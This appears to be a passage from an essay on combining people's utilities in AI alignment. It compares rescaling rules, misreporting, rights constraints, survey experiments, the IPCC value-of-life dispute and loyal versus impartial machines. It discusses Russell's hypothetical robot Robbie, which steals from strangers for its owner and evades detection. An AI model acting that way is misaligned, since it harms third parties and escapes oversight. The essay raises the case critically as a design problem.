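Option B has the highest summed utility when the towns' utilities are scaled to equal range, but A does when they are scaled to equal variance (the average squared distance from the mean), although neither town's preferences change. Northtown cares about little except A, so most of its utilities lie close together. Its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.42, compared with Southtown's 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation enlarges Northtown's utilities more.

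Treating each town as one agent is itself a choice of weights, because it gives 100 Southtowners as much say as 900 Northtowners. If each resident's utility were counted separately on a scale from 0 to 1, A would beat B by 900 to 190.

Equal range, or relative utilitarianism, has the most developed defence. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Haris Aziz compares it to giving each voter one vote. He points out that without some limit, a person who reported the highest utility for every item would receive every item.

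Pivato imagines an arbitrator choosing a general method for settling disputes. One of the arbitrator's principles is that letting one party take everything is as good as letting another do so. Plan A gives Northtown all it could want and Southtown nothing, and plan C does the opposite. If A and C are equally good, the towns' best plans must count equally, as they do under equal range. Pivato also shows that, of the methods that don't depend on anyone's choice of units, equal range has the best expected outcome for someone with an equal chance of being on each side of many future disputes. This result holds for a certain class of randomly generated disputes.

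Under Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom, two people's opposed preferences cancel out if they are equally strong. This leads to equal range because Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the chance of getting one's favourite outcome. If a Northtowner values the pool at 1 and the library at 0.7, her preference for the pool over the library has a strength of 0.3, since moving from the library to the pool is worth as much to her as a 30-percentage-point rise in her chance of getting her favourite outcome. Everybody's preference for their best outcome over their worst therefore has a strength of 1.

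Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who regarded equal capacity as an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding. If science could measure people's real capacities, the measurements would presumably differ from this scale, and Karni and Weymark would still decline to give anyone more because of a larger capacity. They describe their defences of the measure as "contentious". The axiom is therefore a view of fairness, and it can't show that two people's feelings are equally strong.

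### How the rules respond to the list of options

A rescaling rule is applied to a list of options, and its result can depend on how someone draws up that list. Suppose an official enters plan A twice, once with a blue cover and once with a green one. B still wins under equal range, because a duplicate can't change anyone's best or worst option. Under equal variance, the duplicate raises the spread of Northtown's utilities and lowers its multiplier to 2.11, which changes the result, and B now wins by 2.25 to 2.11. Armstrong considers this kind of sensitivity a big worry, although Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill have both argued for equal variance. Armstrong also reports that equal range, the simplest rule, did surprisingly well on such tests.

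But under equal range, adding an extreme option can change which plan wins. Suppose a dreadful plan E is added, which Northtown values at 0 and Southtown at −4. Southtown's range is now five times as wide, so the gap between A and B shrinks from its whole range to a fifth of it. A now beats B by 1.8 to 1.1, although nobody wants E. This gives Northtown a reason to propose plans like E as threats. In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow objected to equal range because adding options can reverse the ranking of others. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no rule for combining utilities avoids this if it satisfies the Pareto principle and makes nobody a dictator.

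A strong wish about something nobody can change causes similar trouble. Suppose a Southtowner wants a footbridge, but wishes 99 times as strongly that the river had taken another course. If her utilities are scaled from 0 to 1 across every outcome she can imagine, her preference for the bridge has a strength of only 0.01. A neighbour who cares only about the bridge has a preference of strength 1, even though the two would make the same choice in every decision either will ever face. Russell's definition of preferences can lead to this result because it covers complete futures.

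If the machine rescales over only the available options, small preferences get too much weight instead. Suppose the choice is between building the bridge and leaving the river as it is. A Southtowner needs the bridge to reach the hospital, and a Northtowner slightly dislikes how it would look. After rescaling, both preferences have a range of 1, so they cancel out. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention a similar case from the 1950s in which the rule treats a one-dollar gamble as equally important to a rich person and a poor one.

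Equal variance has a more alarming defect, because it gives a large multiplier to any demand that few options would meet. Suppose a Northtowner wants to ruin a Southtowner who has insulted him, and will settle for nothing less. Of 100 possible policies, 50 leave the Southtowner alone, 49 punish him moderately and one ruins him. The Northtowner values ruin at 1 and everything else at 0. The Southtowner values being left alone at 1, moderate punishment at 0.5 and ruin at 0. Making their variances equal multiplies the Northtowner's utilities by about 10 and the Southtowner's by about 3.9, so the machine ruins the Southtowner. His multiplier is smaller because he also minds moderate punishment, which spreads out his utilities. (Equal range produces a tie between ruining him and leaving him alone.) Removing malice first, as Russell proposes, would protect this Southtowner, but equal variance would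 still favour any other demand that is hard to meet.

### Misreporting

Rescaling stops people from getting their way by multiplying all their numbers by a million, but they can still gain by changing the numbers' proportions. Under equal range, Northtown could report that B is worth 0 to it instead of 0.1. Plans A, B and C would then tie at 1, and Northtown would prefer a random choice among them to the certainty of B. If everybody did this, people would report only 0s and 1s, and the sum would just count how many people approve of each option. The machine would lose the information about strength of preference that summing was supposed to use.

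Equal variance makes crude exaggeration less useful, because reporting more 0s and 1s increases a person's spread and so reduces their multiplier. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* attributes to Cotton-Barratt a result that the rule resists lying when people don't know what others want. People who do know can still gain by lying. If Southtown pretends that plan C is worthless to it, its reported utilities become 0, 1, 0 and 0, its multiplier rises from 2 to 2.31, and B beats A by 2.55 to 2.38.

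Russell's machine would mostly watch what people do instead of asking them, which makes lying harder. But anyone who knew the machine was watching could still change their behaviour to mislead it, and a town negotiating with its neighbour would have a strong incentive to do so.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objects to utilitarianism by imagining a creature that gains far more utility from any resource than people lose by giving it up. Anyone who maximised summed utility would have to give this "utility monster" everything.

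Some alignment researchers reply that the story depends on a method of comparing different people's utilities, and that someone can be a monster only relative to such a method. If utilities only represent preferences, saying that the monster's are a thousand times larger than a Southtowner's is meaningless, because dividing all the monster's utilities by a thousand would represent its preferences equally well.

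That is correct, and it rules out a monster that differs from others only in the size of its numbers. The danger remains, because a machine that sums utilities must use some method to compare them, and that method may produce other monsters. The vengeful Northtowner is a minor example. Utilitarians who think that utility measures pleasure can't use the reply at all, since on their view one creature might really feel a thousand times as much pleasure as another. They would have to accept the result or restrict the sum.

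Equal range prevents anyone from having more than one unit at stake, but it does so by treating everyone as having the same amount at stake overall. Someone with a painful illness and someone with a mild preference about wallpaper each get a range of 1, unless the machine rescales over enough outcomes to include some where the second person has something serious to lose.

### Poverty lines and direct judgments of welfare

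Fleurbaey and Zuber propose comparing people at an ordinary point, the poverty line, instead of at the extremes. In their *fair utilitarianism*, a small amount of extra money has the same value for everyone at that line. Each person's attitude to risk determines how quickly that value falls as they become richer.

Suppose we measure income in multiples of the poverty line, c. A bold Northtowner has a utility of 2√c and a cautious Southtowner has a utility of −1/c. At the line, a little more income is worth 1 per unit to each of them. The values elsewhere are:

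| Income | Bold Northtowner | Cautious Southtowner |
|---|---|---|
| Half the poverty line | 1.41 | 4 |
| At the poverty line | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the poverty line | 0.71 | 0.25 |

When people are risk-averse, anyone below the poverty line has priority over anyone above it, which roughly matches the purpose of a poverty line. Among the poor, more cautious people have higher priority. Fleurbaey and Zuber contrast this with a scale on which everyone has a utility of 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the poverty line. On that scale, a very cautious person just below the line can have lower priority than a bold person just above it, because the cautious person's utility rises steeply at first and is almost flat by the time it reaches 1.

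Their proposal works well for taxes and health insurance, where the options differ in what people can consume. It is harder to apply to the towns' disagreement about shared facilities and private choice. If a communitarian cares little about money, her utility would have to be multiplied by a large number to make an extra dollar count as much for her as for everyone else. The same multiplication would also give her views on the library more weight in the sum.

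A decider could instead try to judge directly how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk and Fleurbaey and Zuber describe several ways of doing this:

- In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can notice, and treating each step as equal for everyone. A more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income, which gives an advantage to connoisseurs.
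- Happiness surveys ask people to rate their lives. It is unclear whether a Northtowner's seven out of ten means the same as a Southtowner's, and the tenants who had learned to live without schooling might well give high scores.
- Health economists ask how many people in one condition it would take to equal one person in another. The answers already assume that benefits to different people add up, so they can't be used to justify adding.
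- Harsanyi thought that people could imagine having somebody else's life and tastes, and that everyone who did this properly would agree about which life was better. Few of his critics believe in that agreement.

All of these methods use evidence beyond people's preferences, which helps when comparing the interests of someone who is ill with those of someone choosing wallpaper. But they would also commit Russell to a view about what makes lives go well, and he hoped to avoid building such views into machines.

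### The price of a life in the IPCC's 1995 assessment

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested making one dollar worth the same to everyone. Economists do something close to this when they measure a benefit by what people would pay for it and add up the amounts. The result is a weighted sum of utilities that gives the rich larger weights, because an extra dollar means less to them but counts the same.

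Such weights caused controversy for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, in 1995. In a chapter for its second assessment, economists estimated the damage that global warming would do, including deaths. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that they valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones. They based the figures on what communities were willing and able to pay to reduce the risk of death. The Independent gave the values as £940,000 for Europe and North America, £180,000 for the former Soviet Union and £62,500 for developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur.

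India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his colleagues abroad that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work and asked for a single value of life, preferably the higher one. The economist David Pearce, one of the chapter's authors, refused to revise it and called the dispute "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC hadn't asked for one, and averaging wouldn't change the overall conclusions much. He saw no scientific basis for using the higher value everywhere.

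The choice mattered because governments could compare the damage estimate with the cost of cutting emissions. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, argued that governments would conclude they need do little, because the chapter put the damage at 1.5 to 2 per cent of the world's annual product and preventing it would cost more than 2 per cent. David Pearce denied that his work supported inaction. Meyer also found that the values of life assumed poor countries would stay poor, although the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would grow richer.

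Governments approved a revised summary in Montreal that October. According to Hansard (1995), the British government thought the summary already reflected the reservations about unequal values. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. It still puts total damage at a few per cent of world output, but adds that valuing every life at the global average could leave the total unchanged and greatly increase poor countries' share of it. Using the rich countries' value for every life would multiply the total several times.

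For example, suppose Southtowners are rich and Northtowners are poor, and a flood would kill 10 Southtowners and 90 Northtowners.

| Value of each life | Southtown's loss | Northtown's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in Southtown, $100,000 in Northtown | $15 million | $9 million | $24 million |
| Average of $240,000 | $2.4 million | $21.6 million | $24 million |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 million | $135 million | $150 million |

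A flood wall that cost $50 million would fail the first two tests and pass the third. If a smaller budget could protect only one town, the unequal values would favour Southtown and the average would favour Northtown.

The IPCC later moved towards using an average. *The Use of Average Damages*, a passage from its 2001 report, gives a figure of about one million euros per life worldwide. It adds that using an average is equivalent to weighting each person's dollars in inverse proportion to their income. If one person is fifteen times as rich as another, each of the poorer person's dollars counts fifteen times as much, so the poorer person's $100,000 counts as $1.5 million. The passage says that this "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives. IPCC (2007) described it more firmly, as a recommendation meant to treat all human beings as equal.

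David Pearce was right that science doesn't support the higher value, but it doesn't support unequal values either, as a measure of how much people's deaths matter. Economists can observe what people will pay for safety, but adding up the payments without correcting for income is a decision about how to weight people. The economists had at least published their numbers, so the Indian government could see what it was objecting to. Training a language model on many people's pooled judgments also weights those people, usually without anyone writing the weights down.

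## Choices on which groups conflict, and limits on what the sum may trade away

Suppose the machine has a common scale for everyone's utilities, and nobody minds how the other town lives. Residents of the two towns can still want opposite things. Everyone starts with a utility of 10. Closing Southtown's hospital and spending the money on Northtown's would raise each of the 900 Northtowners to 11 and lower each of the 100 Southtowners to 2. Total utility would rise from 10,000 to 10,100, so a machine that maximised the sum would close the hospital.

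The plan fails under maximin because the lowest utility falls from 10 to 2. It also fails under the Nash product. For every nine Northtowners and one Southtowner, the product of their utilities falls from 10 billion (10^10) to about 4.7 billion (11^9 × 2). If the closure left Southtowners at 0 instead of 2, the total would be 9,900 and the plan would fail under the sum too.

A Southtowner can accept Russell's point that any decision-maker would face a tradeoff here and still object to the particular tradeoff that summing utility produces.

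### Numbers and intensity

In a vote, the plan would pass by 900 to 100 whether Southtowners fell to 2 or to 0. If Southtown had a veto, the plan would fail in both cases. The sum differs between the two cases because it depends on how much each person gains or loses as well as how many people are on each side. With nine Northtowners to every Southtowner, the plan passes if each Southtowner loses less than nine times what each Northtowner gains. If Southtown had only ten people, the limit would be ninety times, so members of a very small group can lose a great deal so that others gain slightly.

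A minority's strong preferences can also outweigh those of the majority. Suppose another plan lowers each Northtowner from 10 to 9 and raises each Southtowner from 10 to 20. The total is again 10,100, so the sum favours a plan that nine-tenths of the people oppose. *Intuitions of Compromise*, by Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine, counts this sensitivity to a minority's strong opinions among the sum's drawbacks and calls it fanaticism. The Nash product rejects this plan too, since nine 9s and a 20 multiply to about 7.7 billion, compared with 10 billion for ten 10s, so it does not always side with the minority. It responds to proportional changes, which means that doubling one person's utility only makes up for halving another's.

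The product's result also depends on the baseline, which is zero in these examples. In bargaining theory, where the rule comes from, the baseline is what each side would get if they failed to agree. If the towns would stay at 10 without an agreement, the hospital plan would put Southtowners 8 below the baseline, and they would refuse it. With that baseline, the product gives every group a veto over changes that harm it, which is most useful to groups that are already well off.

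### The distinction between persons

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known reason for objecting to trades like the hospital plan. A prudent person accepts some losses for larger gains later, and Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society as though it were one person. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) illustrates prudence with a visit to the dentist, where the patient who has the unpleasant hour also keeps the teeth. But when Southtown's hospital closes, Southtowners lose 8 each and other people benefit. Robert Nozick objected that a person used in this way "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and that his is the only life he has.

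Utilitarians can answer that they needn't treat society as one person. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, starts from separate people's preferences, although it requires the decider to rank gambles as a single rational person would. Chappell and Meissner add that the 900 Northtowners are separate people too, each with only one life. R. M. Hare thought equal concern for people just means giving equal weight to their interests, which is what the sum does.

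Most of the sum's critics also accept that some people must bear losses without compensation. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer mention taxes on high incomes that pay for help to people in need, and David Brink observes that Rawls's own theory often requires such sacrifices from the wealthy. These examples defeat a general ban on uncompensated losses, but they give little support to the hospital plan. People who pay the taxes will still be comfortable, whereas the plan takes from people who will end up at 2 and gives to people who already have 10.

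Another reply is that Southtowners would have agreed to the plan before they knew where they would live. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 residents would expect a utility of 10.1 with the plan and 10 without it, so by Harsanyi's reasoning they would choose the plan. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to defend maximin. Even if Harsanyi was right about the choice, actual Southtowners never faced it, and they could reasonably ask why an agreement they didn't make should bind them.

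Another complaint is that summing utility treats people as interchangeable. Singer described this view as one in which sentient beings are "receptacles of something valuable", and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents can go into another. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom for one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends utilitarianism against this charge by arguing that each person's welfare is a separate good, so Connie ought to feel torn. An art lover might likewise smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing it.

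This is a good answer to a charge about attitudes, but it doesn't change the decision about the hospital. A decider who regretted each Southtowner's loss separately would still close the hospital if doing so raised total utility.

People who accept Rawls's objection also disagree about what should replace the sum. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the contrast between Rawls's and Nozick's politics to their different views of what matters about persons. Rawls wanted institutions that do as well as possible for the worst off. Nozick, as the philosopher Eric Mack explains, treated rights as moral side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the purpose. Rawls's theory would probably keep Southtown's hospital open. Nozick's answer would depend on who had paid for it. If the money came from Southtown, nobody could take it, but if Northtowners had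 been paying voluntarily, they could stop, however badly off Southtowners became.

### Small gains to many people

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Rescuing him from an hour of severe pain would interrupt a football match that many people are enjoying. Most people judge that the number of viewers doesn't matter. Yet if the hour of pain lowers Jones's utility by 100 and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001, leaving him there produces more total utility once there are more than 100,000 viewers.

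Maximin would rescue Jones, but it has severe problems. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, it would have us give a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth instead of preventing a nuclear war that this person wouldn't live to see.

Many philosophers therefore favour limited aggregation, which adds up people's claims in some conflicts but not in others. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* describes a version in which a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest opposing claim. When a town chooses a site for a playground, the children's claims are about equally strong, so the town should pick the site that more children would use. If a stagehand collapses just before a show, the audience's claims to avoid a short delay are too weak to count, however large the audience is.

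Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest opposing claim. Northtowners would gain 1 each from the hospital plan and Southtowners would lose 8 each, so Northtown's gains don't count, and the plan fails even if Northtown has a billion people. If each Southtowner lost only 4, Northtown's gains would count, and their total of 900 would outweigh Southtown's total loss of 400.

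Derek Parfit explained the judgment about Jones differently. He gave the prioritarian answer that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. A prioritarian rule still adds benefits up, but gives them more importance when they go to people with less. One simple version adds the square roots of people's utilities. The Nash product is another, since it amounts to adding logarithms. The rules differ in how much protection they give Southtown:

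| Rule | Lowest level to which the plan could reduce the 100 Southtowners, with 900 Northtowners gaining 1 each | Northtowners needed to pass a plan that reduces Southtowners to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | About 1 | 801 |
| Sum of square roots | About 3.1 | 1,133 |
| Nash product | About 4.2 | 1,689 |
| Limited aggregation, with a threshold of a quarter | 6 | No number is enough |
| Maximin | 10 | No number is enough |

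Parfit thought that when the small benefits go to the people who are worst off, his explanation did better than Scanlon's refusal to add up different people's claims. For example, it would clearly be better to give five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer than fifty more years to one adult. A rule against adding up the children's smaller benefits would favour the adult. But Parfit's explanation doesn't fully support the judgment about Jones. As long as the priority for worse-off people is finite, some enormous number of football fans would outweigh him.

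### Puzzles for limited aggregation

Parfit also tested the principle that we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute. He imagined a community of just over a million people that applies this principle once on behalf of each member. Everybody gains a year, but if the community had chosen the minutes every time, each person would have gained about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Refusing to add up small benefits has left every member worse off.

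In Parfit's community, everyone gets a turn at receiving the year, but Southtowners don't take turns with Northtowners. If the machine adopted several plans like the hospital closure, each harming Southtown more than the last, repetition would widen the gap between the towns. Chappell and Meissner argue that turns aren't essential because the value of each choice is independent of the others, so a choice that is better on average over many repetitions is also better when made once. Someone who gives priority to worse-off people can reject that independence, because how much a further loss matters depends on what earlier choices have left a person with.

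*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* asks how bad it would be, considered by itself, if a googol people (10^100, more than the atoms in the observable universe) each had to wait a few extra minutes for a show.

- If it is enormously bad, our intuitions about large numbers of small harms are unreliable, and we shouldn't trust them when they tell us to help the stagehand.
- If it is not very bad, harms to separate people seem not to add up even when no stronger claim competes with them.
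- If the answer depends on the alternatives, limited aggregation survives, but the importance of an event then changes with what else could have happened. The paper finds this baffling. A leak under the sink matters more than a wobbly table, even if the leak is much harder to fix.

Utilitarians choose the first answer and cite evidence of scope insensitivity, the tendency to react in much the same way to a million and a billion. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* defends the second. It borrows the philosopher John Taurek's observation that some properties of people add up and others don't. Two slow runners have a combined weight but no combined sprinting ability that could rival Usain Bolt's. The paper suggests that the moral significance of what happens to people, like sprinting ability or curiosity, doesn't add up, because it depends on each person's own point of view. It also admits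 that a thousand deaths may seem disastrous when a single death does not, which is evidence against this view.

Limited aggregation still has defenders. *Relevance Rides Again* examines a newer version that avoids some problems of the older ones by matching competing claims against each other in sequence. And the hospital plan passes because one town has nine times as many people as the other, which is quite ordinary in politics. Doubts about our intuitions on numbers too large to grasp, such as a googol people, therefore do little to defend the plan.

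### The right to life and the weight of a belief

Russell accepts limits on what a group's values can justify. In the reply that Gardels published, he considers a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you when there is no other good reason to do so. He says that your right to life "trumps" the belief "every time", and that this "puts an upper bound on the weight" we might give to religious belief, communitarianism or individualism.

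Designers could build such a limit into a summing machine in several ways. Suppose a Northtown creed requires the sacrifice of a Southtowner, to whom death would be a loss of 5,000. The believers bear her no ill will, so Russell's proposal to ignore malice doesn't protect her. The machine could count her death as a very large loss. It could cap what the belief contributes, either at 1 for each believer or at 4,000 for all of them together. Or it could treat her right to life as outside the sum and, before adding anything up, remove any option that involves killing her.

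| Case | Large loss only | Cap of 1 per believer | Cap of 4,000 on the total | Right outside the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 believers would gain 5 each | She lives | She lives | She lives | She lives |
| 900 believers would gain 6 each | She dies | She lives | She lives | She lives |
| 6,000 believers would gain 6 each | She dies | She dies | She lives | She lives |
| No creed, but killing her would save two other people | She dies | She dies | She dies | She lives |

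Russell's words fit more than one of these designs, since "upper bound on the weight" suggests a cap and "every time" suggests a right outside the sum. The victim outweighs a single believer as long as the sacrifice is worth less than 5,000 to that believer. The victim outweighs nine hundred believers only if it is worth less than about 5.6 to each of them, and eight billion only if it is worth less than a millionth to each. No positive weight per person is low enough to ensure that the right to life wins however many believers there are.

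(If the machine has rescaled everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, her loss can't be very large in the first place. Two believers who wanted nothing more than the sacrifice would then outweigh her by 2 to 1.)

The cap on the total protects her from the belief, however many people hold it. But the belief could still combine with other benefits. If the sacrifice also attracted pilgrims whose spending was worth 1,500 to Northtown, the total would be 5,500 and she would die. Russell's result for one-group choices can also fail under such a cap. If believers' contentment with their existing shrines already fills the cap, the machine has no reason to give a small congregation the new chapel it wants, even though nobody else minds.

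Of these designs, only a right outside the sum guarantees her survival in all four cases. In the last case, that means the machine would not kill her even to save two others. Somebody must also decide how far the right extends. A new road gives everyone in town a tiny chance of dying, so a right that forbade all such risks would forbid nearly everything. A right that covers only deliberate killing would not protect Southtown's hospital, but one that covers every death a machine could prevent would stop the machine from closing almost any hospital.

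Korinek and Balwit (2022) write in *Aligned with Whom* that a designer can put moral duties into a welfare function by giving violations a negative weight, but that good weights are difficult to determine. They describe rights as a way for a society to record what nearly everyone agrees on without ranking everything else. For example, its members might agree that option A is better than both B and C, yet disagree about whether B is better than C. They define an AI system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the part of the ranking that people share.

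This works well for the sacrifice, which nearly everyone outside the creed would rule out. It doesn't settle the hospital plan, because the towns disagree about it. A machine could use agreed rights to rule out some options and the sum to choose among the rest. Russell's remark suggests that he would welcome something like this. The protection would then come from the rights, which people have to agree on separately, not from the sum.

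### What people choose as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine tested whether people favour the sum or the Nash product. They asked participants to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would benefit three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the benefit was a cheaper medical visit, a shorter wait for an appointment, less travelling time or more years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the cost of a visit by these amounts:

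| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

The sum selects the second proposal, which gives the first group almost nothing, and the Nash product selects the third.

The main experiment had four conditions, with 102 participants in each. In 18 scenarios, the sum and the Nash product selected different proposals, and each condition produced 216 responses to these scenarios. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 responses matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. In the other three conditions, participants also saw one or both of two charts. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which was largest for the proposal with the highest sum. The other showed each proposal as a box, whose volume was largest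 for the proposal with the highest Nash product. In these conditions, between 145 and 165 responses matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. Participants also preferred the product's selections to maximin's when the two differed.

These are large differences, but several features of the design limit what they can tell us about the towns:

- The groups were equal in size, so the answers don't show how people would weigh 900 against 100.
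- Every proposal gave every group a gain. The hospital plan imposes a loss.
- The word "compromise" may itself suggest that everybody should get something. People might answer differently if asked which proposal was best.
- All the participants lived in the United States and worked on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test on reading the charts.
- Without charts, people struggled. When the two rules agreed, only 56 of 132 responses picked the option that both favoured, and random guessing would have produced about 44.

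A more basic difficulty is that the numbers described dollars, days, minutes and years, which aren't utilities. Somebody who thinks that the first $51 helps a group more than the next $50 can add up utilities and still choose the third proposal. The product ranks options in the same order as a sum of logarithms, so participants may have been summing utilities that rise more slowly as benefits grow. If so, Russell could accept everything they chose. The researchers also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product whenever the two rules gave different results, but at moderate penalties the results never differed in the scenarios tested. The experiment gives good evidence that people dislike lopsided outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they judge options by the product.

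A later experiment avoids part of this difficulty by using choices about wellbeing itself. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), participants chose between populations with different averages and spreads of life satisfaction, without knowing which position they would have. They were averse to inequality even though no money was involved. But a person who might be among the least satisfied has a selfish reason to avoid wide spreads, so the choices may combine caution with concern for others. One point on a satisfaction scale may also matter more to an unhappy person than to a happy one.

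Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to maximin. Together, the studies suggest that many people want something between the two, which is roughly what the Nash product offers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also argues for the product because it favours broad approval over polarising outcomes. However, a machine that learned only which of two answers each person preferred couldn't apply it.

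How often the sum and the product disagree depends on the problem. They disagreed in about 17 per cent of the researchers' random scenarios, but much less often in data from the Moral Machine project, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save. Weighting countries by population and comparing five at a time, the researchers found 89 disagreements in 12,600 cases. In one, involving Italy, Colombia, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Slovenia, the sum gave top priority to saving more lives, while the product gave it to saving humans over other species.

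The researchers also gave the health scenarios to language models that were current in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 matched the Nash product in 60 to 67 of 72 responses, depending on the condition, and never matched the sum. But when both rules favoured the same option and GPT-4 had no description of either rule, it chose that option in only 16 of 40 responses, so it probably wasn't calculating a product.

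Moore and colleagues call the product contractualist because it models what parties would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues for basing AI directly on agreement. It proposes that systems follow principles that people with different values would endorse after a fair process, and use approximations when working out the full agreement would take too much computation. This is meant to avoid domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. Under this proposal, Southtowners could refuse the hospital plan unless Northtown offered them something in return.

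But agreement doesn't remove the need to compare the two sides. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a fair compromise between two parties as the option that maximises the lower of their two utilities. It measures each party's utility for an option by the share of alternatives the party likes less. The paper states that any theory of compromise requires interpersonal comparisons, but its own measure is open to challenge. A town that would lose its hospital and a town that would lose a car park could rank their options in the same way, and the measure would treat their losses as equal.

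### Machines loyal to one owner or one town

Designers could avoid choosing a rule for everybody by building machines that each serve one person or group. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that follows only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, Robbie might steal from strangers' bank accounts on her behalf. Holding her strictly liable would only give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Even if the law could prevent outright crimes, Robbie would jump queues and exploit legal loopholes, which would become intolerable on a large scale. Russell says people mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't clever enough to find the loopholes.

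He also rejects a fully impartial robot, because nobody would pay for a machine that kept leaving to help strangers, and so nobody would make one. He concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to the price she paid, and that society might have to compensate her for the time Robbie spends on other people.

The economist Robin Hanson defended loyal machines in a review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. He pointed out that any extra weight on Harriet brings the original problem back. Suppose Robbie gives her utility a weight of 1.1 and everyone else's a weight of 1. Robbie would then take $100 for her from a stranger who needs it exactly as much as she does, because that raises the weighted total. Hanson is right, but partial loyalty limits the damage. This Robbie would never impose a loss greater than 1.1 times Harriet's gain, while a wholly loyal robot has no such limit.

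A commenter on Hanson's review suggested that Robbie give great weight to leaving strangers no worse off than they are now, and little weight to making them better off. Robbie could then cook Harriet's dinner without robbing the neighbours. This rule resembles the Nash product with the status quo as its baseline and has the same weakness, because it protects whatever people happen to have already.

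Hanson mainly argues that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so people would have no more trouble with robot servants than with human ones.

This is plausible when the robots are about equally capable and nobody commands many more of them than anyone else. If each resident has one loyal robot, the towns don't meet the second condition, because Northtown has 900 robots and Southtown has 100. Suppose closing the hospital requires Southtown's consent. Southtown's robots would refuse the plan as it stands, because Southtown would lose 800 units of utility. But Northtown would gain 900, so if the towns could transfer utility without loss, Northtown could give Southtown 850 and both would come out ahead. The impartial machine would have closed the hospital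 without compensating Southtown.

Now suppose Northtown can close the hospital without asking Southtown. Northtown's loyal robots would close it even if Southtowners' utility fell to 0, whereas an impartial summing machine would not. Loyal machines therefore serve a minority better than a summing machine does when the minority has enforceable rights, and worse when it doesn't.

Korinek and Balwit call the two aims direct alignment and social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on anyone else. Social alignment also takes account of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model that keeps people on a social network but increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because the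 system doesn't serve his goals. If he knows about it and carries on, the system does what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

Social alignment can exist at several levels. A company's AI system may serve the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers well while harming its competitors. Similarly, a machine that maximised the summed utility of Northtown alone would be impartial among Northtowners and would close the hospital whatever happened to Southtown. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a machine for one town would have clearer instructions than a machine for both. They would accept some externalities. An AI system that displaces some jobs, for example, might still be worth having if its benefits are large enough.

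For conflicts between a system's operator and everyone else, Korinek and Balwit rely partly on controls outside the machine, such as laws, social norms and markets. Their approach is closer to Hanson's than to Russell's, but they want governments to write new rules for AI systems where existing ones fall short, and they don't count on other people's machines for enforcement. They also see a danger in the impartial alternative, in which an altruistic operator would run a system for the good of society. If the operator misread people's preferences, or those preferences changed, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator" unless a democratic process could correct the mistake.

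## Groups that disagree about facts as well as values

In the hospital plan, everyone agreed about what would happen if the hospital closed. Real groups often disagree about what a choice will lead to, and then choosing by summed utility can mean rejecting an option that everybody prefers.

### A bet that both towns want

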